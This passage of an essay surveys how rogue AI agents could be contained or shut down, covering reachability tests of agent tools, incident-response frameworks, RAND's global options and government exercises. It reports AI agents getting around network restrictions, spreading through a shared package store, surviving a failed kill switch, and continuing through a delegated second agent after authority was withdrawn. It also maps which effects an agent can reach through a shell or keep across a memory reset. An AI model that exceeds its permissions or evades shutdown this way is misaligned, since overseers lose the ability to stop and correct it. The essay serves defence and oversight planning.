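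A more familiar case is a computer with no network connection. It looks sealed at almost any moment, but it is linked to the outside whenever somebody plugs in a drive. Stuxnet reached its target on removable media. The remedy is to inspect every drive at every transfer, which takes less work if the facility allows fewer transfers.

The argument has better support in software. Takashita had a trading program with an AI component that was never supposed to place orders. The original safety test searched one file for a list of forbidden names, but the list was out of date. It included an order function that didn't exist in the program and omitted the functions that placed and sold orders. He replaced the test with one that follows every call the program could make from the point where the AI starts, and fails if any route leads to an action the AI may not take.

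He then planted eight holes in a copy of the program. The new test caught all eight and the old one caught two. For example, the old test missed a forbidden function called under another name and one called through a helper function the AI was already using.

This is a small trial, and Takashita wrote the program, the test and the holes himself. His second trial, on a note-taking program, is more informative because the test did badly at first. It reported three functions that could reach a dangerous action, but there were 11. It had overlooked two features of the code that the trading program didn't use. A map of possible paths is only useful if it is complete, which is hard to check from the map itself.

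Finally, he asked a commercial coding agent to list its own tools and what each could do. Its 143 tools had ten kinds of effect. For each kind, he worked out whether the agent could still produce the effect if an operator removed every tool labelled with it except the command shell. The agent could still produce five of the ten through the shell, including changing files and reaching the network. Removing tools blocked the other five, such as sending messages and starting other agents, only because the shell lacked the credentials they needed, so the measure that held up was withholding credentials.

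Six of the ten kinds of effect could also outlast a reset of the agent's memory. They included changes saved to a code repository, messages already sent, and tasks scheduled for later. Removing the tools labelled as network tools prevented none of the six, because the agent had separate tools for them. Blocking all six would make the agent forget, but it also needs them to do its work. The list covers one session, and the agent classified the tools itself, so the exact numbers mean little.

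*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to AI systems in general. It proposes managing the risk through the setting in which a company deploys a system, the resources the system can access, and the permissions it holds.

Containment by reachability assumes the worst case, in which the agent finds every path on the map. It would have helped before the July attack, because every agent could use the shared package store and a map would have shown that path between them. It would help less against an agent that finds a previously unknown flaw, because the map wouldn't include the path that flaw opens.

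### Plans for an AI outside human control

If an agent escapes these limits, someone has to decide what to switch off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. The framework targets the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that such a system needs to survive.

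The framework treats accidents and adversaries differently. In an accident, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, the trouble usually stops when someone separates the systems involved. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for this, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. They act automatically and are quick to reset. An adversary works against the response, so officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Measures of both kinds come in three classes:

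| Class | Effect on ordinary service | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre disrupted | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human approval at checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools used against the agent |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
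| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

Stronger measures do much more harm. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe supply shortages, and that a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. He therefore suggests using each class only when the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measure would. Preparing food supplies and backup power in advance would lower that threshold and make officials less afraid to act.

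Officials also have to eliminate the agent before they restore service. Containment may only leave it dormant, and a few surviving copies would probably be enough to start another outbreak, as with a botnet clean-up. The framework's only sure alternatives are to keep some restrictions indefinitely or to replace the network and computing equipment.

These measures hardly depend on seeing the agent, since a data centre without power runs nothing, but officials do need to see it to decide when to start and end them. The framework leaves detection and verification to future work, and gives little guidance on how officials would distinguish an accident from an adversary. The July attack wouldn't have been easy to classify, since the agents got around restrictions deliberately but their activity faded partly because their runs ended. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that no country could manage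 a widely distributed incident without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. Class 1 measures work only if the agent depends on infrastructure the authorities control, which may not be true of an agent spread across television boxes.

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three extreme options that the United States might be able to use worldwide, alone and at short notice.

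The most destructive measure is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even with that many, nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings shelter it. A windowless building with metal siding, for example, weakens the pulse tenfold. The attack would also do enormous damage to power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

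Shutting down the internet would disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and much else. Vermeer thinks the most practical method may be to disable the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, because American organisations run most of its central servers. But cached records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI might not need the system at all. Cutting physical connections would be slower and incomplete, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables in existence or planned. A shutdown would leave existing copies of the AI in place, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

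A partial shutdown might still slow the outbreak. If it halved the agent's R0 from 2.5 to 1.25, the outbreak would take about ten generations to grow tenfold instead of two and a half.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the agent. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power, while a hunter would look for copies of the agent and delete them. The hunter works like an automated contact tracer, so it would have trouble finding the same hidden cases. Digital vermin wouldn't need to find the agent, but they would slow down everyone else's machines too, and defenders would have released a second self-copying program. Vermeer suggests building in a kill switch, though the agent might find and use it.

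He considers AI programs more promising than the other two options but still speculative, and concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. This conclusion applies only to global measures that one country could take alone. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks are probably essential.

### What people have rehearsed

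Governments have talked through such a crisis, but as far as published accounts show, they have not practised the shutdowns. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held the first federal exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. More than 50 experts took part in the four-hour exercise, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on RAND exercises that came closer to the subject. Each of the four two-hour sessions had 11 to 14 participants, including current and former senior officials. They played the US president's security advisers, facing a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't know who was responsible until a week later in the scenario, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were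 spreading worldwide.

Participants found that their best response depended on the attacker, and that the options were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for war if China was responsible, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They therefore proposed "no-regret" measures that would make sense either way: protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Their approach was close to worst-case estimation, although they reached it through discussion. They also thought the government had little ability to shut down selected systems, didn't know which ones to disconnect first, and had no plan for doing so.

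Military exercises test some of the practical skills. In NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, about 1,800 people spent seven days defending virtual versions of their own countries' infrastructure. One of the two Irish teams lost control of its energy grid and took 10 to 15 minutes to recover it. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes AI as oddly peripheral to the event.

Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios story, reports that OpenAI runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios. It says the industry's planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, who might demand a shutdown after a disaster. Some proposals would require a kill switch on advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems, partly because so many models are free to download.

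Small-scale containment has worked in practice. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of AI agents, and within an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. OpenAI's response to a later incident shows how disruptive caution can be. After a research agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, the company paused all tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models while it checked its fixes, Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) reports.

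Both organisations were running the agents themselves, so they could stop them, but even a shutdown can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that had to pause testing after a kill switch didn't stop an agent. In Eurasia Review's account of how this might happen, an operator withdraws an agent's authority and the screen confirms it, but a second agent working on the first one's behalf carries on through another service. The article recommends that defence programmes test for this under pressure, by withdrawing authority from every delegated process at once and using independent records to confirm that they have all stopped.
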